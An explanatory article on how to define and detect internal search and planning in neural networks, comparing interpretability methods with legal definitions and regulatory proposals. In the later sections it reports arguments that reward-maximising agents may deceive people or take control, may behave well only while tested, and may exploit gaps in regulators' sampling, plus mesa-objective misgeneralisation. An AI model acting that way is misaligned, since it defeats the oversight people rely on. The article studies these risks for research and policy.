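# Operational definitions of internal search and planning in neural networks

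## Search, planning and heuristics in a neural network

Operational definitions of internal search and planning are tests for whether a trained neural network reaches its outputs by generating and comparing alternatives or by a more direct path from input to answer. The question started in machine learning but is now also a legal one, because some AI safety proposals would restrict networks that search or plan inside their own computation. A statute or contract imposing such a restriction needs a definition that an inspector can apply to a particular system. Judging the candidate definitions requires some knowledge of what happens inside a network and of the tools researchers use to study it.

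### Weights, training and activations

A neural network is a program that turns one list of numbers into another. The input might encode a chess position or a sentence, and the output might be a score for each legal move or each possible next word. The network computes the output in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by stored numbers called weights, adds up the products, and usually passes the sums through a simple function, often one that replaces negative numbers with zero. One run from input to output is a forward pass, and the numbers the layers compute are activations. The weights stay fixed between forward passes, while the activations change with the input. Most current language models are transformers, in which each layer adds its results to a shared list of running totals that later layers can read. This design lets researchers split the computation into contributions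 from separate parts, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* explains (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026).

A training algorithm sets a neural network's weights. It runs the network on many examples, measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the difference, and repeats. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, point out that training is itself a search through possible settings of the weights. A network produced by this search doesn't necessarily perform search itself. One that sorts photographs, for example, generally doesn't. A definition of internal search that fails to distinguish the training process from the trained network's own computation would cover every trained network.

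Engineers can record all the weights and activations of a network they control, but these numbers don't come with a description of the method the network carries out. A definition of internal search has to connect the numbers to that method.

### One route, three methods

Route finding is a common example of search, and it is the first one in artint.info's *Problem Solving as Search*, a section of an online AI textbook. Suppose a delivery van must get to the Hospital on a map with four places: Depot, Bridge, Market and Hospital. Five roads join them. Depot to Bridge takes 4 minutes, Depot to Market 5, Bridge to Market 2, Bridge to Hospital 3, and Market to Hospital 4. The straight-line distance to the Hospital is 1 km from the Bridge, 2 km from the Market and 3 km from the Depot. A program gives the driver the next place to head for.

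The program can be a stored table with three lines: from the Depot go to the Bridge, from the Bridge go to the Hospital, from the Market go to the Hospital. Somebody worked out the answers beforehand, and the program only looks them up. The program can also use a rule of thumb that ignores travel times and takes the open road whose far end is closest to the Hospital in a straight line. Or it can compare routes. From the Depot, four routes reach the Hospital without visiting any place twice. They take 7 minutes (by the Bridge), 9 (by the Market), 10 (Bridge, then Market) and 10 (Market, then Bridge), so the program picks the 7-minute route and sends the van to the Bridge.

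| Where the van is | Stored table | Rule of thumb | Comparing routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depot | Bridge | Bridge | Bridge |
| Bridge | Hospital | Hospital | Hospital |
| Market | Hospital | Hospital | Hospital |
| Depot, with the Bridge–Hospital road closed | Bridge | Bridge | Market |

On the ordinary map, the three programs give identical answers from every starting point, so an observer who sees only the answers can't tell them apart. When a road is closed, their answers differ. The comparing program sends the van by the Market, which takes 9 minutes. The rule of thumb sends it to the Bridge and then round by the Market, which takes 10. The stored table sends it to the Bridge and then on to the closed road.

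That test provides some evidence of search, but a program can pass it by looking up stored answers. Five roads, each open or closed, make 32 possible maps, so with three starting points a table of 96 lines reproduces the comparing program's answer in every case. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, described a similar table for chess, a "dictionary" listing every position with its correct move, which would play exactly as well as a machine that calculated each game to the end. He put the number of positions at roughly 10^43 and dismissed the idea as unfeasible. Size rules out a complete table for chess, but not a large set of rules of thumb that together cover most positions anyone is likely to try, so this alternative to search is harder to exclude.

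The conclusions a behavioural test can support depend heavily on its test distribution, the stated population of inputs used to examine the system. If the closed-road maps were in the training data, success on them is weak evidence. More generally, Barez and colleagues note that two models with the same input–output behaviour may compute in radically different ways, one using robust features and the other brittle shortcuts. Hubinger and colleagues likewise define an optimizer by the algorithm a system runs, not by what its behaviour achieves.

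### The terms, applied to the van

Search means generating several candidates, scoring them, and choosing by the scores. Only the comparing program does this. Its candidates are routes, and its objective function, the rule that scores each candidate, is total minutes, where fewer is better. *Searching for Solutions*, from the same textbook on artint.info, uses "search" only for computation inside the agent. This excludes searching the world, as when a robot lifts cushions to find its keys, and looking something up on the web.

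The comparing program also needs a world model, the part of a system that predicts what state follows from an action. Here, it predicts where each road leads and how long it takes to travel. Engineers can build a world model as a separate component, or training can produce one that is spread through the weights with no clear boundaries.

Planning means choosing the present action by forming and evaluating sequences of future actions. The program that compares candidate sequences of moves therefore both searches and plans. A spelling corrector that lists ten similar words and picks the most likely one searches without planning, because it doesn't consider future actions. Researchers in reinforcement learning (training by reward) have conventionally required a system to have an explicit world model to count as planning. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in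 Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, drop that condition so that they can ask whether a network without such a model plans. They define a system as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts under their influence, regardless of how it makes the predictions.

Lookahead is the weakest of the three notions. It means using a representation of future moves or states to choose the present move, whether or not the system compares alternatives. Suppose a program predicts that the van would reach the Bridge at 8:30, just when the road onward closes for repairs, and therefore sends it to the Market. This is lookahead because the program used a predicted future state to make the choice, even though it didn't list or score routes.

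A heuristic is a rule, such as the straight-line rule, that maps features of the present situation to a choice without working through consequences. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) note that a network could learn to play knight forks, where a knight attacks two pieces at once, purely from how the pattern looks on the board. Such a move is often good, and a player can find it without calculating what happens next.

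### Reading activations with a probe

A network's behaviour may not show which method it uses, so researchers turn to its activations. Their most common tool is the probe, a small classifier trained to read a specific piece of information from the activations. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the procedure. The researcher runs the network on many inputs, records the activations at some layer, and labels each input for the property of interest, such as whether the van will pass through the Market. The researcher then trains the probe to predict the labels from the activations alone, without changing the network's weights, and measures the probe's accuracy.

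Many probes are linear, a form that Alain and Bengio introduced in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned number, adds the products, and reads the answer from the total. Researchers restrict probes this way because a more powerful classifier might compute the property itself, and its success would then reflect the probe's ability more than the network's contents.

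Even a simple probe needs a baseline. Bush and colleagues trained matching probes on the raw input to see how much of the accuracy depended on the network's processing. Another control, which Belinkov credits to Hewitt and Liang, is to shuffle the labels at random and train the probe again. A probe can succeed on random labels only by memorising them, so the gap between the two accuracies is more informative than either accuracy alone. A probe may also score poorly because it is too simple to read information that is present.

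These precautions all concern whether the information is present, not whether the network uses it. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) shows the difference with a network small enough to check by hand. The network takes three numbers and outputs their sum. Its middle layer computes three activations: the sum of the first two inputs, the sum of all three, and the third input by itself. The output layer multiplies these by 0, 1 and 0. Given 1, 2 and 3, the activations are 3, 6 and 3, and the output is 6. The network doesn't get this output by adding the first two numbers and then the third, because the output layer multiplies the first activation by zero. Yet a probe on that activation reads the sum of the first two inputs with perfect accuracy, which could wrongly suggest that the network does add them in that order.

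A trained network can also contain such leftovers. This matters for a legal test because a probe that finds "future moves" in a network's activations may have found something that doesn't affect what the network does.

### Changing activations to see what happens

A causal intervention directly tests whether a network uses an activation. The researcher changes or deletes the activation during a forward pass, lets the rest of the computation run, and checks whether the output changes. In the network just described, replacing the first activation with any number leaves the output at 6.

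Geiger and colleagues also describe what a positive result looks like. Suppose another adding network sums its first two inputs at some location and adds the third afterwards. Researchers run it on 4, 5 and 6 and record the activations at that location, which should stand for 9. They then run it on 1, 2 and 3, but swap in the recorded activations partway through. If the hypothesis is right, the output is 9 + 3 = 12 instead of 6. Getting the specific wrong answer that the hypothesis predicts is much stronger evidence than just seeing the output change. Proving the hypothesis requires a match for every pair of inputs. Three digits from 0 to 9 already give a million ordered pairs, so with a large network researchers test a sample, and the conclusion holds for that sample's kind of input.

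This swapping is called activation patching, and its results depend on the choice of the second input. If the two inputs differ in many ways, many activations will differ and the swap will reveal little about any one mechanism. Jenner and colleagues therefore pair each chess position with a copy altered in one small detail.

Deletion is the other common intervention. If a linear probe reads a property along a direction w in the list of activations h, the researcher can subtract the part of h that lies along that direction:

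h′ = h − (h·w / w·w) w

Once the probe can no longer extract the property from h′, the next step is to test whether the network does worse at its task. Belinkov reports that the studies disagree. Giulianelli and colleagues altered the activations that a grammar probe relied on and improved a language model's handling of subject–verb agreement, which suggests that the model used those activations. Elazar and colleagues removed properties that probes could read well, and performance did not necessarily fall much.

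Deleting information from a network doesn't conclusively show whether the network uses it. Barez and colleagues warn that the output may stay the same even if the network uses the information, because it may hold a second copy or reach the same answer by another path. Deletion can also damage neighbouring information and change the output for an unrelated reason.

The van example shows how the two tools would work together. A network trained on thousands of such maps might answer "Bridge" from the Depot. If a probe found the rejected Market route's travel time, 9 minutes, in the network's activations, that would be some evidence of search, because the straight-line rule doesn't need this figure. The researcher could then alter the activations so that they represent the Market route as taking 6 minutes. If the answer switches to "Market", the network uses the travel time to choose a route,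 much as a search would use a score. If the answer stays "Bridge", the network may represent the travel time without using it, or the intervention may have missed a copy.

### Three ordinary programs

A definition of internal search should give sensible results when applied to software that nobody is worried about. Three familiar programs make good test cases because people agree on how they work.

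A thermostat measures a room's temperature, compares it with a set point, and turns the heating on if the room is too cold. It keeps the room near the set point in very different weather, and anyone can change the target by turning a dial, yet it generates no candidates and predicts nothing.

A simple spam filter multiplies features of a message, such as the presence of certain words, by learned weights, adds up the results, and marks the message as spam if the total passes a cut-off. This is plainly a heuristic. But a programmer could get the same labels by writing the filter to compute one score for "spam" and another for "not spam" and return the label with the higher score. Described that way, the filter would meet a loosely worded definition of search, because it scores two candidates and chooses between them by score.

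A hand-written chess program is a genuine case of search. Shannon described the design in 1950. An evaluation function scores a position by its visible features: 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight, and 1 for a pawn, with small corrections for weak pawns and the number of available moves. White's pieces add to the score and Black's subtract from it. The program then chooses a move by a rule called minimax, which assumes the opponent will make the best possible reply. For each move open to White, the program generates every reply by Black, scores the resulting positions, and keeps the lowest score, which corresponds to Black's best reply. White then plays the move whose lowest score is highest.

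In Shannon's illustration, White has three moves and Black has three replies to each. The worst outcomes for White after the three moves are +1, −7 and −6, so the program plays the move that guarantees +1. One of the other moves may well allow a higher score, but Black would not choose the reply that leads to it. A deeper search alternates between highest and lowest scores in the same way, working back from the last move considered to the first. With about 30 legal moves in a typical position, one move by each side already gives around a thousand possibilities, and Shannon put the number of continuations over a 40-move game at 10^120. The program therefore stops at a fixed depth and uses the evaluation function to score the positions it reaches.

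The program explicitly represents its candidates, its objective function and a world model, which is the rules of chess. It searches, plans and looks ahead under any reasonable reading of those words. It also uses a heuristic, because the evaluation function scores a position by its features without calculating further. Programs routinely combine search and heuristics, so a definition that classifies a system as one or the other will often not give a good answer.

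### Three kinds of network under study

Most of the experimental evidence about internal search and planning comes from three kinds of trained network. The first is the policy network of the chess engine Leela Chess Zero, which takes in a single position and outputs a probability for each legal move in one forward pass. Jenner and colleagues studied it with the engine's separate, hand-written search switched off. The second, which Bush and colleagues studied, plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8-by-8 grid. This network runs three rounds of internal computation before each move. The third kind is language models, which are trained to predict the next word or word fragment in a text and produce their answers one fragment at a time, with a forward pass for each.

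## What a legal definition needs, and how current law draws similar lines

Researchers can start with a rough definition of search and refine it through experiments. A legal definition has to work from the start, because a company may owe a fine or lose the right to release a product depending on how its network is classified. *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) derives six requirements for legal definitions from EU and US law and good legislative practice. A definition should be neither over-inclusive nor under-inclusive, and it should be precise, understandable, practicable and flexible. For tests on neural networks, these requirements can be reduced to five: fair notice, repeatable measurement, few errors of over- or under-inclusion, workable cost, and stability as technology changes.

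### Five requirements

Fair notice means that people can tell in advance what the law forbids, and the vagueness doctrine protects it in US constitutional law. In Connally v. General Construction Company (1926), the Supreme Court held that a statute violates due process if people of ordinary intelligence "must necessarily guess at its meaning and differ as to its application". The case concerned an Oklahoma law that punished state contractors for paying less than the "current rate" of daily wages in the "locality". Employers in the same area paid different rates, and nobody could say where a locality ended, so both terms were vague even though they sound measurable. EU law has a similar principle of legal certainty. Schuett quotes the Court of Justice as saying that individuals must be able to "ascertain unequivocally what their rights and obligations are".

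*Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review published by the Institute for Law & AI, discusses another criterion, that developers should ideally be able to tell whether a rule covers a model before they deploy it or even build it. A rule about internal search makes this difficult before training, because developers don't choose whether the network will search internally and can only check afterwards. A ban on training such networks would therefore punish developers for a result that even a careful developer couldn't foresee. A duty to test the finished network before release would avoid this problem.

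The law also has to define its terms. The same review notes that courts in many jurisdictions give legal terms their ordinary meaning, and in ordinary English a web search engine searches and a calendar app helps with planning.

A measurement is repeatable if two competent inspectors reach the same verdict on the same network. Schuett rates definitions based on technical approaches, such as reinforcement learning, as precise because it is easy to determine which approach a system uses. That is true of reinforcement learning because engineers choose the training method and keep records of it. Internal search is also a technical approach, but a network may use it without anyone having chosen it. Inspectors have to infer it from activations, and their answer can depend on which probe, intervention and test distribution they use.

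Schuett calls a definition over-inclusive if it covers cases that don't need regulating given the rule's objective, and under-inclusive if it misses cases that do. A definition based on search can go wrong in two ways. The test may give the wrong result, for instance by mistaking a large set of rules of thumb for search. Or the test may be right, but search may have little to do with the danger. Schuett gives game-playing agents as an example of harmless systems that a rule on reinforcement learning would cover. A rule on search would have the same problem, because even a perfect detector would flag a chess network that uses search, and no safety proposal is aimed at such a system.

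How easily a legal definition can be applied depends on what information the people applying it usually have. Schuett's example of an impracticable definition is the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. Courts couldn't run one every time they had to decide whether a system counts as AI. Practicability is also a serious constraint on tests for internal search, which need access to weights, specialist staff and many experiments on forward passes.

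Legal definitions are hard to keep stable because laws usually regulate a measurable proxy for what legislators care about, and the proxy can stop tracking it. In the 1990s, US export controls set the threshold for a "high-performance computer" at 195 million theoretical operations per second. Hardware improved so quickly that officials had to update the figure six times within a decade, according to *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*. The review also cites the Outer Space Treaty, which banned placing weapons of mass destruction "in orbit". The Soviet Union then developed a system that could position nuclear weapons in space without technically putting them in orbit. If a law banned search inside a network, developers could respond similarly by moving the search into ordinary code around it.

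These requirements tend to conflict. Schuett judges that existing definitions of AI are flexible, and some have lasted for decades, but that they are imprecise and cover both too much and too little. Inspectors can usually apply a numerical threshold consistently, but thresholds tend to go out of date.

### How a contract differs

A statute needs a much broader definition than a contract does, because it binds companies that never agreed to it, including some that will look for loopholes, and has to cover networks that nobody has built yet. The parties to a contract choose its terms. For example, a hospital buying scheduling software could require the supplier to submit one version of a network to a particular laboratory for testing on an agreed set of inputs, and both sides could agree to accept the laboratory's verdict as final. They could also choose a cut-off that a legislature would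 struggle to justify, decide in advance who pays for a mistaken verdict, and renegotiate when the technology changes.

Vague wording also has milder consequences in a contract than in a statute. The vagueness doctrine protects people against the state. In a private dispute, a court will normally try to work out what the parties meant, though it may refuse to enforce a term that is too indefinite. The losing side usually owes money rather than facing a criminal penalty. But a customer can't inspect a supplier's weights unless the supplier agrees, whereas a statute can compel access. A test that is too narrow or too expensive for a statute may therefore still be useful in a contract, if the contract grants the access it requires.

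### The EU guidelines on "AI system"

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) contain an official attempt to distinguish search from heuristics. They explain how to apply the definition of "AI system" in the EU's AI Act, which covers software only if it meets that definition. Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that, among other things, "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". Whether software qualifies depends largely on the meaning of "infers". Recital 12, in the Act's preamble, excludes systems that run on "rules defined solely by natural persons". It lists two families of AI techniques: machine learning, and approaches that reason from knowledge or rules that people have encoded.

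Paragraph 39 of the guidelines covers systems that use encoded knowledge. These systems can reason through operations such as "sorting, searching, matching, chaining", and the paragraph lists "search and optimisation methods" among its examples. On this paragraph alone, a hand-written program that searches would seem to use an AI technique.

Paragraph 48 then excludes systems based on "classical heuristics", such as a chess program that uses minimax with a heuristic evaluation function. This is Shannon's design, and the Commission excludes it because it can assess positions without first learning from data. The paragraph uses "heuristic" for any experience-based method for finding approximate solutions efficiently, whether or not it works through consequences. A search can therefore be a heuristic in the Commission's sense.

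The hand-written chess program uses a search method, which paragraph 39 counts as an AI technique, yet the Commission gives the program as an example of software outside the definition. Reading paragraph 39 as requiring encoded human expertise, and paragraph 48 as covering programs that only follow fixed rules, does not clearly separate the two categories. Shannon's piece values are encoded human expertise, and the early medical expert systems that paragraph 39 counts as AI also applied rules that people had written. Paragraph 55 mentions "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" without explaining how they differ. Since paragraph 48 names the chess program, a lawyer would probably advise that it falls outside the Act. The same reasoning can't be used for the program that compares van routes, because neither paragraph mentions it.

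Paragraph 42 complicates the classification of programs that combine search with learning, because it excludes systems that speed up or approximate established optimisation methods. These include machine learning models that supply "learned approximations, heuristics, or search strategies". The guidelines give examples such as models that approximate cloud processes in weather simulations and models that help allocate satellite bandwidth. According to paragraph 45, these models' adjustments improve computational performance without changing the system's decision-making model "in an intelligent way".

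Suppose a programmer replaces Shannon's evaluation function with a trained neural network and keeps the minimax search. The program now depends on learning from data, so the Commission's reason for excluding the original no longer applies. But the network could also count as a learned heuristic that makes an established search more efficient, which would exclude the program again under paragraph 42. That depends on whether choosing a chess move by minimax is "mathematical optimisation", which the guidelines don't settle.

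| Program | Grounds for including it | Grounds for excluding it |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written minimax chess program | Uses a search method (paragraph 39) | Named example of a classical heuristic (48) |
| The same program with a learned evaluation function | Learns from data (32) | Arguably a learned heuristic that speeds up an established method (42) |
| Chess policy network with no search code around it | Learns from data through a neural network (32, 38) | None that clearly applies |
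| Spam filter with learned weights | Spam detection is a named example of supervised learning (33) | A basic statistical learning rule might perform as well (49) |

This boundary depends mostly on whether a system learns from data. The chess policy network counts as an AI system whether it searches internally or relies entirely on pattern recognition, while the program that explicitly searches is excluded. The boundary would therefore give almost no help to a regulator concerned about internal search.

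The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) objected to other parts of the text in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025), a response published the day after the European Commission released the draft in February 2025. Its first objection concerned paragraph 42, which mentions logistic regression, a standard statistical method that adds up weighted features to estimate a probability, among traditional optimisation techniques outside the definition. ICCL argued that a system using logistic regression to decide who qualifies for public assistance would fall within the Act, because the learning then shapes decisions about people. The spam filter raises the same difficulty, since paragraph 33 presents spam detection as AI even though spam filters are often built with logistic regression.

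ICCL also found that paragraph 42 contradicts Recital 12. The recital treats the capacity to infer as going beyond basic data processing, but under paragraph 42 some systems can infer without going beyond it. ICCL also called the Commission's reasons for some exclusions strange. Paragraph 42 treats many years of use as a sign that a system is only basic data processing, and paragraph 49 excludes systems whose performance a basic statistical rule could match. ICCL considered the length of use irrelevant. It is also an unstable criterion, since any technique that lasts will eventually meet it.

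The version adopted on 29 July 2025 kept the passages that ICCL had criticised. The law firm Matheson, in *EU Commission publishes Guidelines on definition of an “AI system”*, likewise concluded that the guidelines don't provide the legal certainty businesses had hoped for. The Commission had promised updates "as necessary" in its announcement, *The Commission publishes guidelines on AI system definition* (2025), but none appears to have followed. Mayer Brown's legal update of 30 July 2026, *EU AI Act News* (2026), lists new guidance on risk classification, general-purpose models and transparency, but none on the definition of an AI system. Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows that the amending law of July 2026, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, left Article 3(1) unchanged.

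The Commission didn't intend the guidelines as a mechanical test. They aren't binding, only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, and paragraph 62 rules out any automatic determination. Ambiguity in the definition also matters fairly little at this stage, because most AI systems that meet it face no requirements under the Act. Similar ambiguity would do more damage in a law that banned networks that search or required licenses for them, because meeting the definition would be enough to trigger the restriction.

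### "Planning" in US law

The US definition of AI in section 238(g) of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2019, which Schuett reproduces, includes the word "planning". One of its five alternative descriptions covers artificial systems that solve tasks requiring "human-like perception, cognition, planning, learning, communication, or physical action". This wording describes the task rather than the method, so if finding a delivery route requires human-like planning, the stored table of van directions and the program that compares routes both qualify.

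Another of the five descriptions does concern method, covering software agents and robots designed to act rationally that achieve goals using "perception, planning, reasoning, learning, communicating, decision-making, and acting". But planning is only one of the seven items, and the definition includes no test for detecting it. Neither this act nor the EU's AI Act imposes a duty or a ban solely because a system uses internal search or planning. The same is true of the two US state laws on frontier AI considered next, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

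### Thresholds based on compute and revenue

Laws on the most capable models use quantities that a developer can find in its own records. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 floating point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets the threshold for a frontier model at 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents.

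An inspector can estimate training compute without examining a single activation. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, gives a common approximation for language models:

training operations ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of weights, and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. Llama 3.1 405B, a language model from Meta, has 405 billion weights and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. Its training therefore took about 6 × 405 billion × 15 trillion = 3.6 × 10^25 operations, which is well above the EU threshold and below California's. Two inspectors with the same records will get the same answer, and a developer can do the calculation before training begins. This gives compute a large advantage on fair notice, repeatability and cost.

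The compute threshold can be inaccurate because it measures the computation used in training, which lawmakers use as a stand-in for capability. The AI Act therefore treats the figure as a presumption. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will, but can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Article 51(3) directs the Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary as technology changes, for instance if better algorithms achieve the same results with less computation. The figure was still 10^25 after the July 2026 amendments, according to Osborne Clarke's text.

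Revenue is even further removed than compute from what happens inside a network, because it describes the developer. A revenue threshold therefore treats all of a company's models the same, whether or not they search. It does keep the burden off small firms, and accountants already calculate revenue. Neither compute nor revenue can stand in for a definition of search. A compute threshold would cover a very large model that never plans, while a small Sokoban-playing network that plans every move would fall far below any such threshold.

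### The proposal to ban long-term planning agents

Some researchers want the law to refer to planning directly. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, 2024), Cohen, Kolt, Bengio, Hadfield and Russell proposed that developers should not be allowed to build sufficiently capable "long-term planning agents", and that governments should strictly control the resources needed to build them. Their main concern is an agent trained to maximise a reward. If people might withhold the reward, the agent has a strong incentive to deceive them or take control from them. They argue that other agents with long-term goals have similar incentives.

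Kraus, who hosts the Center for AI Policy's podcast, read out the definition in a 2024 interview with Cohen. It covers any algorithm "designed to produce plans" that favours one plan over another because it expects the first to be "more conducive to a given goal over a long time horizon". This closely matches the technical sense of planning, in which an algorithm forms sequences of actions and evaluates them by their expected results.

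Taken alone, the definition covers much ordinary software. A retirement calculator that compares savings schedules and recommends the one with the highest expected pension after thirty years produces plans, prefers one to another, and has a long time horizon. The program that compares van routes falls outside the definition only because its journeys take minutes, and the definition doesn't specify how long the horizon must be. The proposal relies on its capability condition to exempt such programs.

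That condition is about resources. In a passage that Osogami quotes, Cohen and colleagues would treat systems as "dangerously capable" if their developers used enough resources in training for the dangerous capabilities to be possible. They don't use a behavioural test because they think testing a sufficiently capable agent is unlikely to reveal the danger. Cohen told Kraus that an agent that realises it is being tested has a reason to behave well until deployment. If this is right, years of good test results on weaker agents would be little evidence about agents that can recognise a test.

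The article doesn't specify how many resources are enough. In the interview, Cohen suggested writing the definition into law alongside proxies for capability, and described training compute as a possible but crude one. He mentioned cut-offs from 10^20-something to perhaps 10^30-something operations, a range far too wide for a statute. He would exempt systems that purely imitate humans. He accepted that the ban would catch some harmless agents, and wasn't optimistic about drawing a very tight boundary around the dangerous ones.

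The word "designed" could refer only to the developer's purpose, or it could also cover whatever method training happens to produce. Under the first reading, an inspector can apply the rule fairly easily by consulting training records and design documents, but the rule would miss a network that learned to plan when its developers only wanted it to predict text. The second reading would include that network, but the inspector would need a reliable test for planning inside it. Kraus asked Cohen whether current language models were reinforcement learners or imitators. Cohen answered that "we don't really know" and called them a hybrid, though technically reinforcement learners if developers had trained them on human feedback. A company trying to comply with the ban, or to claim the exemption for imitators, would need a clearer answer.

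### Limiting how long an agent acts alone

Osogami, a researcher at IBM, accepts the concern about long-term planning agents but doubts that training compute can identify them. Much of an agent's reasoning ability can come from computation during use, such as searching through possible steps before acting, and new techniques can achieve the same capability with less training. Limits on computation during use also have problems, such as deciding what counts as one run. Osogami therefore proposes regulating the number of actions an agent may take before a human has to step in.

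The developer first lists the actions available to the agent, such as searching the web or calling an outside program, and removes any that are dangerous by themselves. The remaining risk is that a long series of individually harmless actions can lead to a harmful result. If experience shows that all sequences of T − 1 actions carry very low risk, whatever the starting conditions, the agent may take T actions in a row. It then stops or continues under close human supervision. Developers would submit the list of actions, the proposed limit and the safety evidence to a regulator, which would decide whether to allow deployment.

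An inspector could check compliance from a log, without examining the network's internals. The count would exclude individual tokens and internal reasoning steps, and could be limited to actions with effects outside the agent. For several agents working together, Osogami would count the actions in their combined graph, but he has no solution for agents that cooperate by chance.

The count depends heavily on what qualifies as one action. An agent that writes a program with a thousand steps and runs it with a single command might have taken one action or a thousand. The safety evidence is also harder to obtain than the simple rule suggests. With 10 permitted actions there are 100,000 possible sequences of five and 10 billion of ten, so nobody can try them all. The regulator would have to test a sample, and a capable agent may choose the unusual sequences that the sample missed. Osogami presents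 the proposal as a baseline for further research and claims only that the number of dangerous possibilities grows with length, not that every longer sequence is more dangerous.

An action limit sorts systems very differently from a definition of search. A thermostat switches the heating on and off thousands of times a year without human approval, so a single limit for all systems would soon stop it. Osogami avoids this by setting a separate limit for each type of agent, so a thermostat's long safety record could justify a very high one. A network that compared thousands of plans internally and then gave a person one piece of advice, however, would use only one action.

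## The mesa-optimizer definition

For a ban on planning agents to cover planning that a network learned in training, inspectors need a description of what to look for inside the network. Hubinger and colleagues offered one in 2019. They call a system an optimizer if it is "internally searching through a search space" for elements that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". The space can consist of possible outputs, policies, plans, strategies "or similar".

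Training is an optimizer in this sense, and developers choose its objective. If the resulting network is also an optimizer, Hubinger and colleagues call it a mesa-optimizer, using "mesa" as the opposite of "meta", and call its objective the mesa-objective. They worry that the two objectives can differ. Suppose developers reward an agent for reaching doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. The agent may instead learn to head for red things, and nobody will notice the difference until it encounters a blue door.

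### Why the definition ignores behaviour

A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but Hubinger and colleagues don't count it as an optimizer because it runs no algorithm. Its designer did the searching, by considering possible tools for the job. They generally don't count image classifiers as optimizers either, although training has optimized them for accuracy.

It is hard to exclude the bottle cap with a definition based on effects, because for any object, someone can write an objective that gives 1 if the object does exactly what it does and 0 otherwise, and the object will score perfectly. A definition based on mechanism avoids this problem. It also separates the program that compares van routes from the 96-line table that gives the same answers, since Hubinger and colleagues never count a model that learns each answer independently as a mesa-optimizer.

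Hubinger gave another reason in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP. Two networks can behave identically in training, one by searching and the other by using a collection of heuristics, and then behave very differently in new situations. The host, Daniel Filan, objected that training mostly selects networks for their behaviour. Hubinger agreed but said that when several networks behave equally well, which one training produces depends on its other biases, such as a bias toward simple networks. Those biases act on the internals, so predicting whether training will produce an optimizer requires knowing what an optimizer looks like inside.

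The disadvantage is that an inspector can't apply the definition from outside the network. Hubinger told Filan that researchers couldn't yet see inside models well enough to know whether they search, although others have since described a Sokoban-playing network as a concrete mesa-optimizer. The 2019 paper acknowledges that there is "no general and precise definition" of an optimizer, and that the lack of a formal specification makes it hard to verify whether a network is one. Hubinger and colleagues wrote the definition to organise research and never claimed that it could serve as a legal definition in a statute.

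### What an examiner would have to find

The definition applies to the whole network. Hubinger and colleagues warn against picturing a mesa-optimizer as a smaller agent inside the network, so an examiner who found a search in a few layers would have to classify the entire network. They don't say how much of the network's activity has to be search, so a language model that searches only when given a chess puzzle might or might not qualify. The origin of the search also matters. TreeQN, a game-playing network, has a tree search that its designers built in. Hubinger and colleagues call it an optimizer by design, so a rule covering only mesa-optimizers might miss it.

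To show that a network is "internally searching", an examiner would need to find candidates in its activations and a process that moves from worse ones to better ones. The paper sets no minimum number of candidates. In its two main examples, a planning algorithm compares many plans, while gradient descent, the usual training algorithm, repeatedly adjusts a single set of weights. The definition therefore covers more than choosing among several scored candidates.

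The examiner would also have to say what the candidates are. In a network that routes vans, they might be routes. The phrase "or similar" leaves the definition's list of candidates open, which helps when a network represents its options in an unfamiliar way but gives little guidance on where to look.

To identify the objective function, the examiner would need a causal intervention showing that a score affects the choice. The paper doesn't say whether a network would qualify if it ranks pairs of options without scoring them, or if it uses different criteria on different inputs.

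"Explicitly represented" is the hardest part of the definition to apply. In the online discussion *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?*, the original poster takes "explicit" to mean that someone could easily extract the information. Another participant asks why an objective stored in a neural network's connections wouldn't count. If ease of extraction is the test, a network could become a mesa-optimizer just because somebody published a better tool for reading it, but if any encoding counts, the word "explicitly" excludes almost nothing.

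An objective can be misread even when it is written in readable code. Filan described a badly written maze program with a variable called "my_utility", set to the length of the path, and a function called "my_maximizer" that actually minimises whatever it receives. Someone who read only the names would conclude that the program finds the longest path, but it finds the shortest. Hubinger answered that the true objective is the negative of the labelled one, and that a tool showing the labels without the implementation would mislead an examiner. Similarly, a probe can find path length in a network's activations without revealing whether later layers select for long paths or short ones.

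### A classifier with 1,000 labels

A network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories seems to meet the wording of the definition. For each label, its last layer multiplies the activations from the layer below by that label's stored weights and adds up the products. The network then returns the label with the highest total. The labels are possible outputs, which Hubinger and colleagues list as a kind of search space, and the network scores every label by a rule stored in its weights. However, the same paper uses image classifiers to illustrate networks that generally don't optimize.

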